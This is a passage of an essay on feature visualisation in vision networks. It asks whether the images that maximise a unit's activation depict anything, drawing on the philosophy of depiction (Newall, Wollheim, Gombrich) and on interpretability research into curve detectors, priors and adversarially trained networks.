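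The evidence from faces is mixed on how far the two coincide. In *Faces in Places*, eight people saw pairs of video patches for 20 milliseconds per pair and moved their eyes towards the patch that seemed to be a face. An automatic face detector had wrongly reported a face in one patch of each pair and correctly rejected the other. People chose the detector's mistake 55.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and all eight showed a slight preference for it. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected five thousand photographs of objects in which people see faces, and found a large gap between people and a modern face detector. They suggest that this is partly because humans evolved to detect animal faces as well as human ones.

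*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* reports that networks that divide an image into patches and learn from photographs without labels impose a template of their own even on pure noise. A high activation is therefore weak evidence that an image contains the kind of thing that excites the unit in ordinary photographs. Someone who argues that a dog is the right thing to see in an image because the unit shaped its marks still has to explain what makes the dog right. For a photograph, the usual answer is that a dog was in front of the camera.

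## The view that the unit makes one reading right, as the scene does for a photograph

A photograph can depict something that nobody meant it to depict. Newall gives the examples of a relative whose head bobs up just as someone takes the picture, a passer-by who crosses the background unnoticed, and a person who takes a photograph by accident while fumbling with the camera. If the result is in focus, it depicts whatever the camera was pointing at, so a viewer who sees the passer-by in the background is right. The operator of a feature visualisation program also starts a mechanical process without knowing what will appear. If such a process can set a standard of correctness for a snapshot, it may be able to set one for a maximising image, with the unit taking the place of the scene.

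### What sets the standard for a photograph

Philosophers mostly agree that the snapshot depicts the passer-by, but they disagree about why. Wollheim thought that what a photograph depicts depends on the causal process as well as the maker's intention. Kemp (2016), in *Science Versus the Humanities*, defends Wollheim against Hyman's optical theory of depiction, but finds it hard to disagree with Hyman about photographs and shadows on walls, where the relation between image and object seems to be simply a matter of geometry or optics.

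Hopkins still appeals to intention, but to that of the camera's designer, who intends the camera to depict whatever it points at when it works properly. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the operator pressed the button on purpose. Newall points out that Hopkins could have cited Louis Daguerre's English patent of 1839 for the "spontaneous reproduction" of images in a camera obscura. But children and people of every culture understand photographs, and hardly any of them have read that patent. Newall adds that if Daguerre had only wanted to help operators depict what they chose, we would still understand accidental photographs as we do now.

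Lopes uses a picture's source, rather than intention, as the standard. On his account, every picture carries information from a source, and a viewer understands the picture only if she identifies that source correctly. The snapshot's source is the passer-by. Newall accepts that pictures carry information in this way but denies that the source is always the subject. Michelangelo used drawings of a male model for the Libyan Sibyl on the Sistine Chapel ceiling. The fresco probably preserves some information about the man's body, but it would be absurd to say that it depicts him.

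Newall's other example is Rembrandt's *Bathsheba*. Several medical researchers have concluded from the shape of the left breast in the painting that the model, Hendrickje Stoffels, was ill, and their proposed diagnoses include breast cancer and two kinds of mastitis. Suppose she did have cancer, and Rembrandt copied the shape without knowing what it meant. The cancer would then be a source of information in the painting, so Lopes's account seems to imply that the painting depicts it. Newall says it depicts only a breast of that shape. Painters leave things out, invent details and work from memory or from other paintings, so nobody can rely on a detail that the painter did not intend. A photograph of Stoffels would have been a reliable guide. A doctor diagnosing a patient from pictures made by someone without medical training would prefer photographs to drawings.

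Newall derives a single rule from these cases, that the standard comes from the information about its subject that a picture can reliably convey, given how it was made. Painting reliably conveys what the painter intends, and photography what was in front of the camera, because the photograph would not have shown a passer-by if the passer-by had not been there.

The rule depends on a tacit agreement about what pictures are for. Newall imagines a society whose photographers take pictures at random and file them by what they look like. A photographer who wants to depict a horse picks a photograph from the "horse" file, even if the camera was pointing at a cloud. Such a society could exist, but it could not use photographs as documents. Marchetti (2026), in *Triangulating Depiction*, also treats the standard of correctness as one of the norms that govern pictures as cultural products. Researchers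 make maximising images to learn about units, so a standard that serves this purpose would have to concern the unit.

### Newall's rule and the maximising image

Newall wrote about paintings and photographs and set digitally manipulated pictures aside, so applying the rule to maximising images extends it. A maximising image depends on the unit because another unit would usually have led to a different image, just as pointing a camera at something else with the same lens and exposure gives a different photograph.

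This dependence does not involve anyone's beliefs about what will appear. Magnus (2024), in *Generative AI and Photographic Transparency*, says the same of images that programs generate from written prompts, and concludes that they are like photographs in this respect. A person who writes a prompt at least names what she wants to see, whereas a researcher who maximises unit 143 gives the program only the unit's position in the network.

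The next step is to ask what the method reliably conveys. It conveys that a particular arrangement of pixels produces a very high activation, which is true whatever anyone sees in the arrangement. A standard for what people see needs a further link between the thing they name and the unit's behaviour. One way to state it is that Y is the right thing to see in a maximising image if and only if

1. viewers can see Y in the image, and
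2. the unit responds to Y, meaning that adding Y to an image generally raises a(x) and removing it generally lowers a(x).

The first condition is Wollheim's, and the second replaces the maker's intention with a fact about the unit. By this standard, it is right to see fur in the image for unit 143 and wrong to see the top of a dog's head, however easily people see it, just as it is wrong to see the friend's face in Pontormo's portrait. The standard also explains why the noise produced by optimisation without a prior depicts nothing. The noise depends on the unit as closely as any image could, but people can't see anything in it.

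In *Depiction and synthetic images*, Masotti (2026) argues that AI-generated images are counterexamples to the view that depiction requires an intention about the object, but that the same images also provide serious counterexamples to theories without this requirement. Masotti doubts that philosophers can rescue the appeal to intention by revising it, and finds it counterintuitive to say that the images depict nothing. A defender of the two conditions could avoid part of this dispute by claiming only that the conditions make readings of the image right or wrong, and leaving open whether this is enough for depiction.

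### Causes and their companions

*Feature Visualization* gives a reason to expect maximising images to meet the second condition, though it doesn't discuss depiction. Instead of making an image, one could search a large collection for the photographs that excite the unit most, but these also contain whatever usually accompanies the thing that excites it. The article argues that optimisation, by contrast, separates the causes of the unit's behaviour from things that merely correlate with them.

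*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes unit 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Many of the photographs that excite the unit most strongly show clocks, so someone who had only the photographs might conclude that it detects clocks. The maximising image, however, shows curves, which the researchers count as evidence that the unit responds to the curve of the clock's edge rather than to the clock.

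Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, say that feature visualisation "establishes a causal link", because the program added everything in the image to make the unit fire more. This is a little too strong, since the program adds whatever raises the value of the whole formula, which includes the prior and sometimes a term that rewards differences between images. *Feature Visualization* warns that this term can introduce unrelated details such as eyes.

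The gradient shows that changing certain pixels raises the unit's activation. It doesn't show whether a viewer should describe those pixels as a "curve", an "edge" or the "rim of a round object", which depends on what they have in common with other images that excite the unit. To find out, researchers have to measure the unit's response to images that weren't made by maximising that response.

### How researchers tested the curve detectors

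*Curve Detectors* reports many such measurements on a family of ten units in layer 3b, each of which appears to respond to curves at one orientation. The maximising images contained curves even when the researchers added the term that rewards differences between the images.

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly unit 379 had responded to them. He labelled each as having a curve at the unit's orientation, an imperfect curve, no curve, or a curve more than 45 degrees away from that orientation. His labels corresponded well to the activations. The photographs that excited the unit most contained curves like the one in the maximising image, while those that excited it weakly had curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Curves at opposing orientations produced the most negative values, which the network then sets to zero.

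The unit's strong responses are very rare. It fires for only 11% of the image regions it receives, and usually weakly. To judge which responses matter most, the researchers multiplied each activation by its probability:

contribution of activation a = a · p(a)

Here p(a) is how often the activation a occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the unit. They may be right, but a sceptic would need more evidence than the 55% figure.

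After looking at hundreds of curves during the labelling, Cammarata also began to see after-images and could not tell whether a faint curve was in the photograph or only in his perception, a problem that students of pareidolia would recognise. The researchers then made images that showed which earlier units had affected unit 379, and saw curves in many of them. They suggested that the unit was a "superhuman curve detector" in these cases. But they had made these images by feature visualisation too, so someone who suspects that people read shapes into such images would have the same doubt about these.

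The experiments with drawings are more convincing, because the experimenters knew exactly what the drawings contained. They drew curves with different orientations and radii. The best of these raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and resembled the maximising image in orientation and curvature. The colour of the curve and whether the shape was filled made little difference. Angles excited the unit less than curves did, and its response increased as the experimenters rounded the corner into an arc. In another experiment, as they rotated photographs that excited one of the units, its activation gradually fell and that of the unit for the next orientation rose.

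Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then built a small network by hand, using what they had learned from the connections in the original. Its units responded to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the original ones. Someone who distrusts maximising images could accept this result and the results with drawings, since neither depends on what people see in the images. But the drawings also showed that changes in a curve that a person could barely perceive sometimes altered the activation by several standard deviations, so "responds to curves" is true of the unit only as a generalisation.

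*Curve Detectors* calls reading these images "a bit of a skill", and one difficulty is knowing which details to attribute to the unit. The maximising images for curve detectors contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing. The researchers think the units really do respond weakly to such lines, which a viewer might dismiss as a quirk of the method. The units may respond this way because wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, or as a side effect of how the network detects curves. In Hopkins's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, educated viewers use a similar skill to discount odd anatomy that belongs to a picture's style. With a maximising image, viewers need further measurements to know which oddities to discount.

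### From curves to dogs

The curve experiments show that a reading of a maximising image can be right about the unit. They are weaker evidence that the image depicts anything, because a curve, unlike a dog, can actually be on the image's surface. The maximising image for unit 379 has curved lines on it, so a viewer who reports curves may only be describing the marks, not seeing something else in them, as seeing-in requires.

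*Zoom In* includes a more suitable example, a unit that the researchers believe detects dogs' heads in any pose. They say that the geometry in its maximising image is impossible but very informative, and that photographs confirm their interpretation. They also propose testing it with computer-generated dogs' heads seen from different angles. If the interpretation is correct, a dog's head is the right thing to see in the image, but under what Terrone calls the feature-standard, the viewer should not conclude that any dog has a head of that shape. However, *Zoom In* provides much less evidence for this unit than for the curve detectors.

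Other units count against the idea that researchers only find familiar things. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a region and smooth, coarse variation on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts them with curve detectors, whose existence was not very surprising. Olah and colleagues at first found the high-low frequency detectors confusing, but came to think that they help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected this interpretation, so it is hard to explain as a projection of something they expected to see.

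A plausible first reading can be wrong. Unit 406 in layer 4a appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs revealed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. *Curve Detectors* presents the unit as an example of how subjective interpretation can be, because somebody has to decide whether to describe what it detects as an abstract shape or an object. But the evidence favours the object, because the tilted rim of a cup explains the responses at the other angles and a simple curve does not.

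### The people behind the fence

The people in the maximising image for "fence" are like a passer-by in a snapshot in that nobody intended viewers to see them. The researchers who made the image also found a few people behind fences in the training photographs. This shows that the network received such scenes during training, but not that people raise the unit's activation, because something that appears in a few photographs may not affect how the unit responds. The training photographs therefore do not settle what is in the image as the scene in front of a camera does for a snapshot. The researchers nevertheless concluded that a photograph of a fence would look more fence-like to the network if there were people behind the fence. They could have tested this by adding people to photographs of fences, or removing them, and measuring the unit's activation each time, but they do not report doing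 so.

The researchers submitted one of the training photographs to Google's reverse image search. The search returned the Wikipedia entry for chain-link fencing, although the person in the photograph was more prominent than the fence. They thought Google's system was probably connected to ImageNet, but acknowledged that nobody could verify this. In any case, the photograph contained a fence, so the result does not show that the person influenced the search.

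"People behind a fence" is therefore plausible but unproven under the two conditions for a correct reading. The deserts that the researchers saw in the sunglasses had no basis in the training photographs. We do not know how often other unexpected details in maximising images do have one, because the researchers selected images that showed something unexpected about the photographs.

The example also shows that either the training photographs or the unit could play the role of the scene. Suppose the photographs contain people but the unit's activation does not depend on the people. A viewer who sees people in the image would be right about the photographs but wrong about the unit. A researcher studying bias in a collection of photographs may care mainly about the photographs, but one who wants to understand the network needs to judge the reading by the unit.

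### Where the comparison with a camera fails

A photograph of a dog depends on a dog that was in front of the lens. A maximising image depends on a unit, but its supposed subject is something else, since nobody sees a unit in it. Newall's account of painting offers a closer comparison. A painter who has no suit of armour to copy can try out marks until they engage her ability to recognise armour. She acquired that ability by seeing armour, so the information in her painting ultimately comes from real armour. Feature visualisation similarly adjusts marks until a unit responds to them, and the unit responds as it does because of its training on photographs.

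This comparison keeps a connection with real dogs but loses some of the photograph's advantages. Newall thinks photographs are reliable because they are made by relatively simple processes, and training a network is far from simple. The painter also intends viewers to see armour, and for Newall her intention sets the standard, rather than her ability to recognise armour. Someone who wants the unit to set the standard still has to show by experiment that the method conveys what the unit responds to.

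Photographs also differ from maximising images in showing particular things. Jagnow (2023), in *The Particularity of Photographic Experience*, argues that when you see a dog in a photograph, your visual state represents the very dog that was in front of the camera. It makes no sense to ask which dog appears in the maximising image for a dog-head unit. But on Terrone's account, illustrations in bird books give information about a kind of bird without showing any particular one, and they are still pictures. A maximising image could likewise be about dogs in general.

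But a bird-book illustrator knows which kind she is drawing, whereas a researcher has to discover the kind and decide how broadly to describe it. Kemp discusses a related difficulty that Hyman raised for Wollheim, in which an artist means to depict a larch but depicts a spruce. Kemp replies that the artist also meant to depict a tree, and that this more general intention takes precedence. This reply doesn't help with a unit, because a unit has no intentions. "Dog fur", "fur" and "a texture with the colours of dog fur" all fit much of what excites unit 143, and the spoon supports the broadest description. Measuring the unit's response to more images would narrow the choice, but more than one defensible description might remain.

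Another difference is that a maximising image shows only the extreme of the unit's range. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that optimisation generally gives one extremely positive example, and perhaps a very negative one, whereas a collection of photographs shows what excites the unit to different degrees. *Curve Detectors* considers whether a unit might behave quite differently at ordinary activations, or respond weakly to something else that never appears in the extreme image. The researchers checked this for unit 379 with photographs from the whole range, and found that its response declined as the curves became less like the one in the maximising image. Without such a check, Newall's rule would support only a claim about what excites the unit most. Whether people can use the images to predict the unit's response to ordinary photographs is a separate question for experiments.

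### Units that respond to several unrelated things

The comparison is hardest to maintain for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* describes unit 55 in layer mixed4e as responding to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In*, which shares two authors with it, describes the same unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The later description omits foxes and adds cat legs, so at least one of the two must be incomplete or wrong.

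Olah and colleagues argue that the unit responds to both cats and cars, rather than to some subtle feature they share, because its maximising images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. This argument depends partly on how people read the images, and someone could object that cats and cars share a feature people have no word for. If Olah and colleagues are right, a cat and a car are both correct things to see, much as a double exposure can depict two scenes. But a single maximising image in which only a cat is visible would not show that the unit also responds to cars.

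The usual remedy is to make a varied set of images. In *Feature Visualization*, the program measures how similar two images are by comparing which channels are active together in each. For every pair of channels i and j in a layer, it calculates

G(i, j) = the sum, over all positions, of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j)

G(i, j) is large if both channels are strongly active at the same positions. The program writes all these values for image a as a list, v(a), and calculates

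diversity = − the sum, over all pairs of different images a and b, of v(a) · v(b) / (|v(a)| |v(b)|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. The minus sign makes the diversity score rise as the images become less alike. The program maximises this score together with the unit's activation, so it searches for images that differ from one another and still excite the unit.

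For unit 9 in layer mixed5a, adding the diversity term produced several kinds of ball, and for unit 55 it revealed the cars as well as the animals. A set of images therefore comes closer to a series of photographs taken from different positions. However, some differences between the images may come from the diversity term rather than the unit. *Feature Visualization* says that the images can differ in unnatural ways, and that for unit 9 one might have wanted footballs clearly separated from golf balls and tennis balls. Other researchers have grouped the training photographs by the activations they produce and made an image for each group. *Feature Visualization* says that this can separate the kinds more naturally, but may be less helpful for understanding how the network will behave on different data.

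Another response is to consider a combination of units instead of a single one. *Zoom In* suggests that polysemantic units result from superposition, in which a network spreads one feature across many units, presumably to fit in more features than it has units. If so, a combination of units may have a simpler interpretation than any of its members. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) looks for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few components at a time. It reports that at least some units that researchers could not interpret contribute to features that they can.

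Researchers can also make a maximising image for a combination of units. A viewer who sees only a cat in such an image may be entirely right about the combination, but she would be only partly right about unit 55, because the fronts of cars excite it too.

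## The view that the recognisable object comes from the prior

A program that makes a maximising image usually raises the unit's activation while keeping the image close to the look of a photograph, a constraint called the prior. Photographs mostly contain recognisable objects, so the prior alone might produce something like a cat's face, whatever the unit responds to. If so, the marks do favour a cat, and a viewer who sees one isn't supplying it herself, as she would with an inkblot, but the cat she sees is evidence of the prior's effect rather than of what the unit responds to.

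### Why optimisation alone gives noise

The main support for this view comes from images made without a prior. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of the output unit for "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. CaffeNet classified the unit's maximising image as a bell pepper, but people see only fine noise in unnatural colours. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. A network may classify an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich, although people still see a bus.

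The noise comes partly from how networks shrink an image from layer to layer, by skipping positions or merging neighbouring ones. When the program works backwards through these layers to calculate the gradient, some pixels get much larger values than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern, and repeated steps build this pattern into the image. *Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands why the noise forms. It also says that some of what the unit detects tends to appear after a very long optimisation, though the noise still dominates.

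A more general explanation comes from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise many times, and each time followed the gradient until a classifier gave a chosen category a probability above 0.9. They then measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. One of their measures is

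d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If the images differ along a single direction, d is 1, and if they differ equally along a thousand directions, d is 1,000. The images were small, with 3,072 numbers each. For photographs of one category, d was about 10. For the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that category, it was about 3,060.

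The network confidently classifies an enormous range of images as cats, but people would see a cat in only a tiny fraction of them. The range is so large that some of these images lie close to any starting point, so the search reaches one that still looks like noise. Feature visualisation usually continues past that point, but nothing in the formula directs it towards the few images in which people would see a cat. Salvatore and colleagues found the same in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Images that very closely matched "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, and varied in about as many directions as images that matched a string of random letters.

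### An example with four pixels

To avoid the noise, researchers often subtract a penalty from the activation:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here R(x) is large for images that look unlike photographs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Others limit the search to a particular set of images. Either way, the prior can put something into the image that has no effect on the unit, as a very small example shows. Suppose an image has four pixels, whose values may be positive or negative, and a unit's activation is

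a(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0x₃ + 2x₄

Brightening pixel 1 or pixel 4 raises the activation, brightening pixel 2 lowers it, and pixel 3 makes no difference. The program could raise the activation for ever by making the values more extreme, so suppose also that every image has length 1, meaning that the squares of its four values add up to 1. The best image then has the same proportions as the weights. The length of (2, −1, 0, 2) is √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3, and dividing by 3 gives

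x* = (0.67, −0.33, 0, 0.67), with activation 3

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. A prior might therefore force pixels 1 and 2 to share one value, p, and pixels 3 and 4 to share another, q. The activation becomes 2p − p + 2q = p + 2q, and the condition on length becomes 2p² + 2q² = 1. The activation is highest when q is twice p, which gives

x* = (0.32, 0.32, 0.63, 0.63), with activation 1.58

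Pixel 3 is now one of the two brightest, although the unit's activation does not depend on it. Pixel 2 is also bright, although the unit responds more when that pixel is dark. Someone who saw only this image would conclude that the unit responds mainly to brightness in the second half of the image, which is right about pixel 4 but wrong about pixel 3.

The mistake can't be seen in the image, but a simple experiment reveals it. Setting pixel 3 to zero leaves the activation at 1.58, and setting pixel 2 to zero raises it to 1.90. The prior produced the bright pair by copying the brightness of pixel 4, which the unit responds to, onto a neighbour that the unit does not respond to.

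### Priors that researchers design by hand

Penalties on fine detail work much like the rule in the example. The most common is total variation, the sum of the differences between each pixel and its neighbours. Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress noise but also weaken sharp edges, which the unit may well respond to. A bilateral filter reduces this problem by smoothing the image while preserving its edges.

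Another approach is to move the image at random during the optimisation. For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels before each step, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Noise that excites a unit tends to depend on the exact position of every pixel, so it loses its effect when the image moves, while an eye or a curve still excites the unit. A dog's head is harder to attribute to this prior than to any of the others, because the only information it contains about photographs is that a small movement doesn't change what they show.

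Researchers can also change how the program represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that make one side lighter than the other to fine ones that produce grain. A program that works in Fourier space adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, scaled so that the fine ones no longer dominate each step. This changes the path of the search, which may therefore end at a different image, although every image is still possible and produces the same activation as before. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method acts as a prior or only speeds up the search. The activation was still rising after very many steps, which suggests it only adds speed, but the method also seemed to reduce noise when the researchers switched off everything else.

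Even with a dozen kinds of random transformation, working in Fourier space gave poor images for large recent networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, examined a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. They found that its maximising images contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their own method, MACO, relies on the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its light and dark bands fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore sets every magnitude to its average over a large collection of photographs and lets the program adjust only the phases:

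x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, r is the fixed list of magnitudes and φ is the list of phases. Because the magnitudes are fixed, the program cannot make the spectrum less natural to get a higher activation, as it could if unnatural spectra were only penalised. But an average spectrum does not specify any particular object, so if a cat appears in the image, the arrangement of phases that produced it came from following the unit's gradient.

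### Image generators

Much more information about photographs enters the process with an image generator, a second network that has learned to turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. In a method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the code has 4,096 numbers, and the program adjusts the code rather than the pixels:

h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

G(h) is the image the generator makes from the code h, and R(h) keeps the code within its usual range. The program can only reach images that the generator can produce. For output units, the results look more like photographs than those of any earlier method.

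Nguyen and colleagues interpret all these methods with one equation from probability theory. If y is the category that a unit stands for, then

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

The first term on the right measures how plausible x is as an image, and the second measures how confidently the network assigns x to the category. Each step follows the gradient of both. If every image counts as equally plausible, the gradient of the first term is zero, and the program produces noise. On this account, the two terms together produce the bell pepper in a legible image, so it makes little sense to ask which of them produced it. We can still ask which details would change if one of the terms were different.

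*Feature Visualization* warns that when images are made with a generator, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. The same doubt applies to an experiment in which people named the objects in such images. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but two of their cases are evidence against the idea that a generator simply supplies familiar things. In one, they trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels. The images made to excite its units had swapped colours too, even though they had trained the generator to imitate ordinary photographs.

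The other case concerns a network that writes captions. Researchers searched for images that would make it write "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. The generator could produce birds, and a person who knew the caption would have expected one. When the researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The missing birds had correctly pointed to a fault in the network, and the fault was visible despite the generator and viewers' expectations.

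### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work applies older priors to new targets. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) presents a single procedure for vision transformers and convolutional networks such as GoogLeNet, including their intermediate layers. *SALVE* (2025) makes images for the components that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network, using random transformations and penalties on total variation and extreme pixel values.

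*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) departs further from the original idea by not maximising the activation at all. It uses real images as references. For an output unit, these are photographs of its category, and for an inner unit, they are the patches of photographs that excite it most. The method adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those for the reference images. To do this, it sorts both sets of activations by size and reduces the differences between values of the same rank. This discourages repetition, because an image that repeats one eye fifty times would produce far too many high activations.

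When Görgün and colleagues showed VITAL's images to the network they had studied, the common classifier ResNet50, it assigned 99.9% of them to the intended category, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, which had no part in making the images, named the category correctly for 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. These impressive results measure whether the object is recognisable. Because the reference images already contain the object, a program that imitates them could also reproduce things that merely accompany it. The researchers give the example of grass, which appears behind many animals and activates parts of the network even when the unit being visualised responds to a beak. They therefore weight each activation for inner units by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit, though how well this removes the grass depends on the quality of the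 estimate.

Görgün and colleagues compare some of their images to paintings by Édouard Manet, which are not realistic but still easy to understand. They see diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, as a promising way to make the images more realistic, but warn that such a model could add details of its own.

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), Szokalski and Modrzejewski study units inside a diffusion model. They first make a starting image by amplifying the chosen unit while the model generates a picture. They then optimise a compressed version of that image to excite the unit, with several of the usual penalties, and convert the result back into pixels. To compare starting points, they tested six channels and six components from a sparse autoencoder. When they started from random noise instead, all twelve results were noise.

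Their experiments provide good evidence on both sides. In an early test, one channel's starting image contained something like a house. Someone who had seen only that image could easily have called the channel a house detector, but the same shape appeared for unrelated channels whenever the researchers used the same random numbers, so it had nothing to do with the channel. For another component, the optimisation added a pattern that the starting image had lacked. The final images contained strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, although images made by amplifying the component had no consistent diagonal. The training images that excited this component confirmed the pattern, since they shared a composition along the same diagonal but had no object in common.

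The image for a third component at first showed a muddy texture like a crowd. With larger random movements and a penalty that kept the compressed values in their usual range, the image changed to cables. Cables also appeared in training images that excited the component. On the simplest version of the view that the object comes from the prior, a stronger prior should have made the image a worse guide to the component, but here it made the image a better one. However, Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose their settings by eye and kept changes that made the results look better, which favours recognisable images whether or not they are accurate.

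### Legibility and fidelity

Offert argued in 2017 that using a prior is already an interpretation of the network, made before anyone looks at the image, because the prior expresses the network's state in terms of natural images. The two researchers who saw deserts in reflections on sunglasses later generalised this, claiming that the more legible a maximising image is, the less faithfully it represents the network.

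On this view, an image made without a prior may be the closest possible record of what excites a unit, but it looks like noise and people can see nothing in it. To make it legible, researchers have to add constraints, which come from how the world looks to people rather than from the network. Every constraint therefore moves the image away from the network's own way of representing things. Penalties on fine detail change only the texture, but a generator also pushes the image towards separate, whole objects. A network need not represent objects as wholes. It may spread the parts of a dog over many units and use the same units for other animals. If so, an image of one coherent dog wrongly suggests that a single unit represents the whole dog.

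The two researchers conclude from this that maximising images are closer to illustrations than to photographs, which directly challenges the view that the unit plays the role of the scene before the camera. They call the images "technical metapictures". The art theorist W. J. T. Mitchell used "metapicture" for pictures about pictures, such as those that make a viewer think about what seeing a picture involves. A maximising image is similarly about seeing, because the amount of work needed to make it legible measures how far a network's vision is from ours. The researchers still consider the images useful, for instance for finding oddities in a collection of training photographs. The term does not conflict with Wollheim, because a picture about pictures can still have a dog in it, and viewers can be right or wrong about the dog.

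The MACO results give some support to the trade-off. Fel and colleagues removed parts of their method one by one and measured the activation of output units in a vision transformer. Removing the random cropping raised the activation from 5.05 to 8.18, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7. At each step the images became less like photographs of the category, by the researchers' measure, so the most natural-looking images were not the ones that excited these units most.

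But the same results show that greater legibility doesn't always mean lower fidelity. The complete MACO method reached an activation of 5.12, compared with 3.22 for the older Fourier method with its random transformations, and MACO's images were also more like photographs. A badly chosen prior can reduce the activation without making the image more natural, so a better one can improve both.

It is also unclear what an image should be faithful to. Any prior can only hinder a search for which of all possible images excites a unit most. But a network in ordinary use receives photographs, and almost no possible images are photographs, so a researcher who wants to know how the unit behaves in ordinary use has good reason to exclude the noise. Szokalski and Modrzejewski raised one channel's activation to 14.3, when its usual range was 3 to 5, and got a jumble of eyes, paws and feathers. That image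 gives accurate information about an extreme case, but it isn't obviously more faithful to the channel than an image with an activation of 5 would be.

Fel and colleagues raise a related concern about their own method. They caution that realistic images don't necessarily explain a network, which may rely on misleading features that only an unnatural-looking image would reveal. This is the most serious form of the worry, because a prior could then hide the features a researcher most needs to find.

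### Gombrich's schema and correction

Legible images need something besides the unit, which fits Gombrich's account of how artists work. In *Art and Illusion* he argues that an artist has to start from a schema, a stock form for a head, a castle or an animal, and correct it until it fits the subject well enough, rather than simply copy what he sees. One of his examples is a print from around 1600 of a stranded whale. The artist seems to have mistaken a flipper for an ear and put it too close to the eye, where a more familiar animal would have an ear.

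The whale's ear and the brightness of pixel 3 both come from a rule about how things usually look, which supplied a detail that the subject does not support. The comparison works best for Szokalski and Modrzejewski's method, in which the program starts with a picture and modifies it in response to the unit. Their twelve failures without a starting image also fit Gombrich's claim that correction needs a starting point. A generator is more like an artist's whole stock of schemata, which the program selects from and combines.

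The comparison fails for priors that apply throughout the optimisation. Gombrich's artist can abandon any part of his schema when he notices that it doesn't fit, but MACO's magnitudes stay fixed even if the unit would respond much more strongly to an unusual spectrum. The artist also compares his drawing with the whale to see whether they look alike, whereas the program only increases a number. And when researchers adjust their settings until an image looks clearer, they make it more familiar, while Gombrich's artist changes a familiar form to match something he has not drawn before.

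Gombrich draws a less sceptical conclusion from schemata than the two researchers draw from priors. He held that a picture is neither true nor false until somebody adds a caption. The whale print misinforms only those who take the ear as information about whales, and even they can learn from it that the animal is huge and has a forked tail. Likewise, if the prior supplied the smooth background and the shape of the cat's cheeks, the caption "this unit responds to cats" may still be true, although "this unit responds to cats with cheeks like these" may be false.

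### Networks that need little or no prior

The claim that recognisable objects come from the prior makes a prediction. If researchers use no prior, no recognisable object should appear, whichever network they study. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that for some networks this is false. The networks had gone through adversarial training, which aims to make them resistant to small changes in the image. Ordinary training reduces a network's average error on its training images. Adversarial training reduces

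the average, over training images x, of the largest error that any change δ to x can cause, where the length of δ is at most ε

so the network has to classify each photograph correctly even after the most harmful small change.

Engstrom and colleagues maximised units in the last layer before the output, using the gradient alone. The images from an ordinary network looked meaningless or stayed close to the starting image, while those from the adversarially trained network contained recognisable features. The same unit gave the same feature whether the search began from random noise or from different photographs, so the starting image is unlikely to have supplied it. The feature was also present in the test photographs that excited the unit most, which shows that the unit responds to it in real photographs too.

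Other work supports the same conclusion. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial training makes it possible to generate recognisable images from CLIP's internal activations. Different random starts gave images with the same content, though sometimes mirrored. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) obtained convincing images by following the gradients of networks designed to limit how fast the output can change with the image. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), both people and other networks, including ordinary ones, classified synthetic images made from adversarially trained networks more accurately than those made from ordinary networks. This suggests that the difference lies in the images and does not depend on human imagination.

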